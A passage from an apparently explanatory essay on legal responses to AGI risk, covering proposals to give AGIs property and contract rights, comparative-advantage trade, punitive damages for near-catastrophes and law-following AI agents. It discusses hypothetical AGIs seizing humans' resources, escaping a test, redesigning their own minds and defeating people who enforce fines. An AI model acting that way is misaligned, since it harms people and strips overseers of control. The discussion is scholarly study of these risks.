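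They proposed small trades instead, such as people giving an AGI computing time in return for a cure for a disease. For this the AGI would need the right to make contracts, own what it earned, and sue anyone who robbed or threatened it, but not the right to vote. If trade raises each side's score for mutual peace from 3 to 7, peace is worth more than attacking a peaceful partner, which still scores 5. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so in this example trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

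Hanson and Hubbard had made related arguments before 2014, so the old objection applies: trade protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein replied that, because of comparative advantage, people could still have something to offer long after AGIs were better at everything. Suppose an AGI can spend an hour either designing drugs worth $1,000 or answering 100 letters, and a person needs five hours to answer the same letters. The AGI gains by paying the person $200 to answer the letters and spending its hour designing drugs.

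Sotala and Yampolskiy had already objected that an AGI might do better to replace its trading partner. If the land and energy that support the person for those five hours could run a second AGI for an hour, that AGI could produce another $1,000 worth of drugs. The first AGI would then gain more by taking the land and energy than by trading. Property law forbids this, but can prevent it only if someone can enforce the law against the AGI.

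Salib and Goldstein conceded that rights might help AGIs become powerful enough to displace people. They answered that an AGI with property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it for buying weapons or redesigning its own mind. This would solve one of Hallevy's problems, because a fine would take something the machine could use. But a fine would not stop an AGI that was confident it could defeat the people collecting it.

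Other proposals keep the duties on humans or their companies. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested that courts should award extra damages after a small accident that could have been a catastrophe. Suppose an AI escapes from a test and does $1 million of damage, and the court finds a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would have caused a $10 trillion disaster. The company would owe a further $1 billion, which the court could still order it to pay because the disaster had not happened. The difficulty, which Posner also faced with particle accelerators, is that somebody has to estimate that chance.

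In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, and three co-authors argued that developers should build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. The speeding experiment at We Robot in 2013 showed how differently programmers can apply even a simple rule. A modern AI can read the statute and earlier cases itself, but someone still has to decide how strictly it should obey the law, and which country's law it should follow when they conflict.

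By 2026 AGI-risk organisations were also publishing legal arguments. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to reduce catastrophic risks, published Tsalidis's case against AI personhood. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, propose letting an AGI own property and sue.
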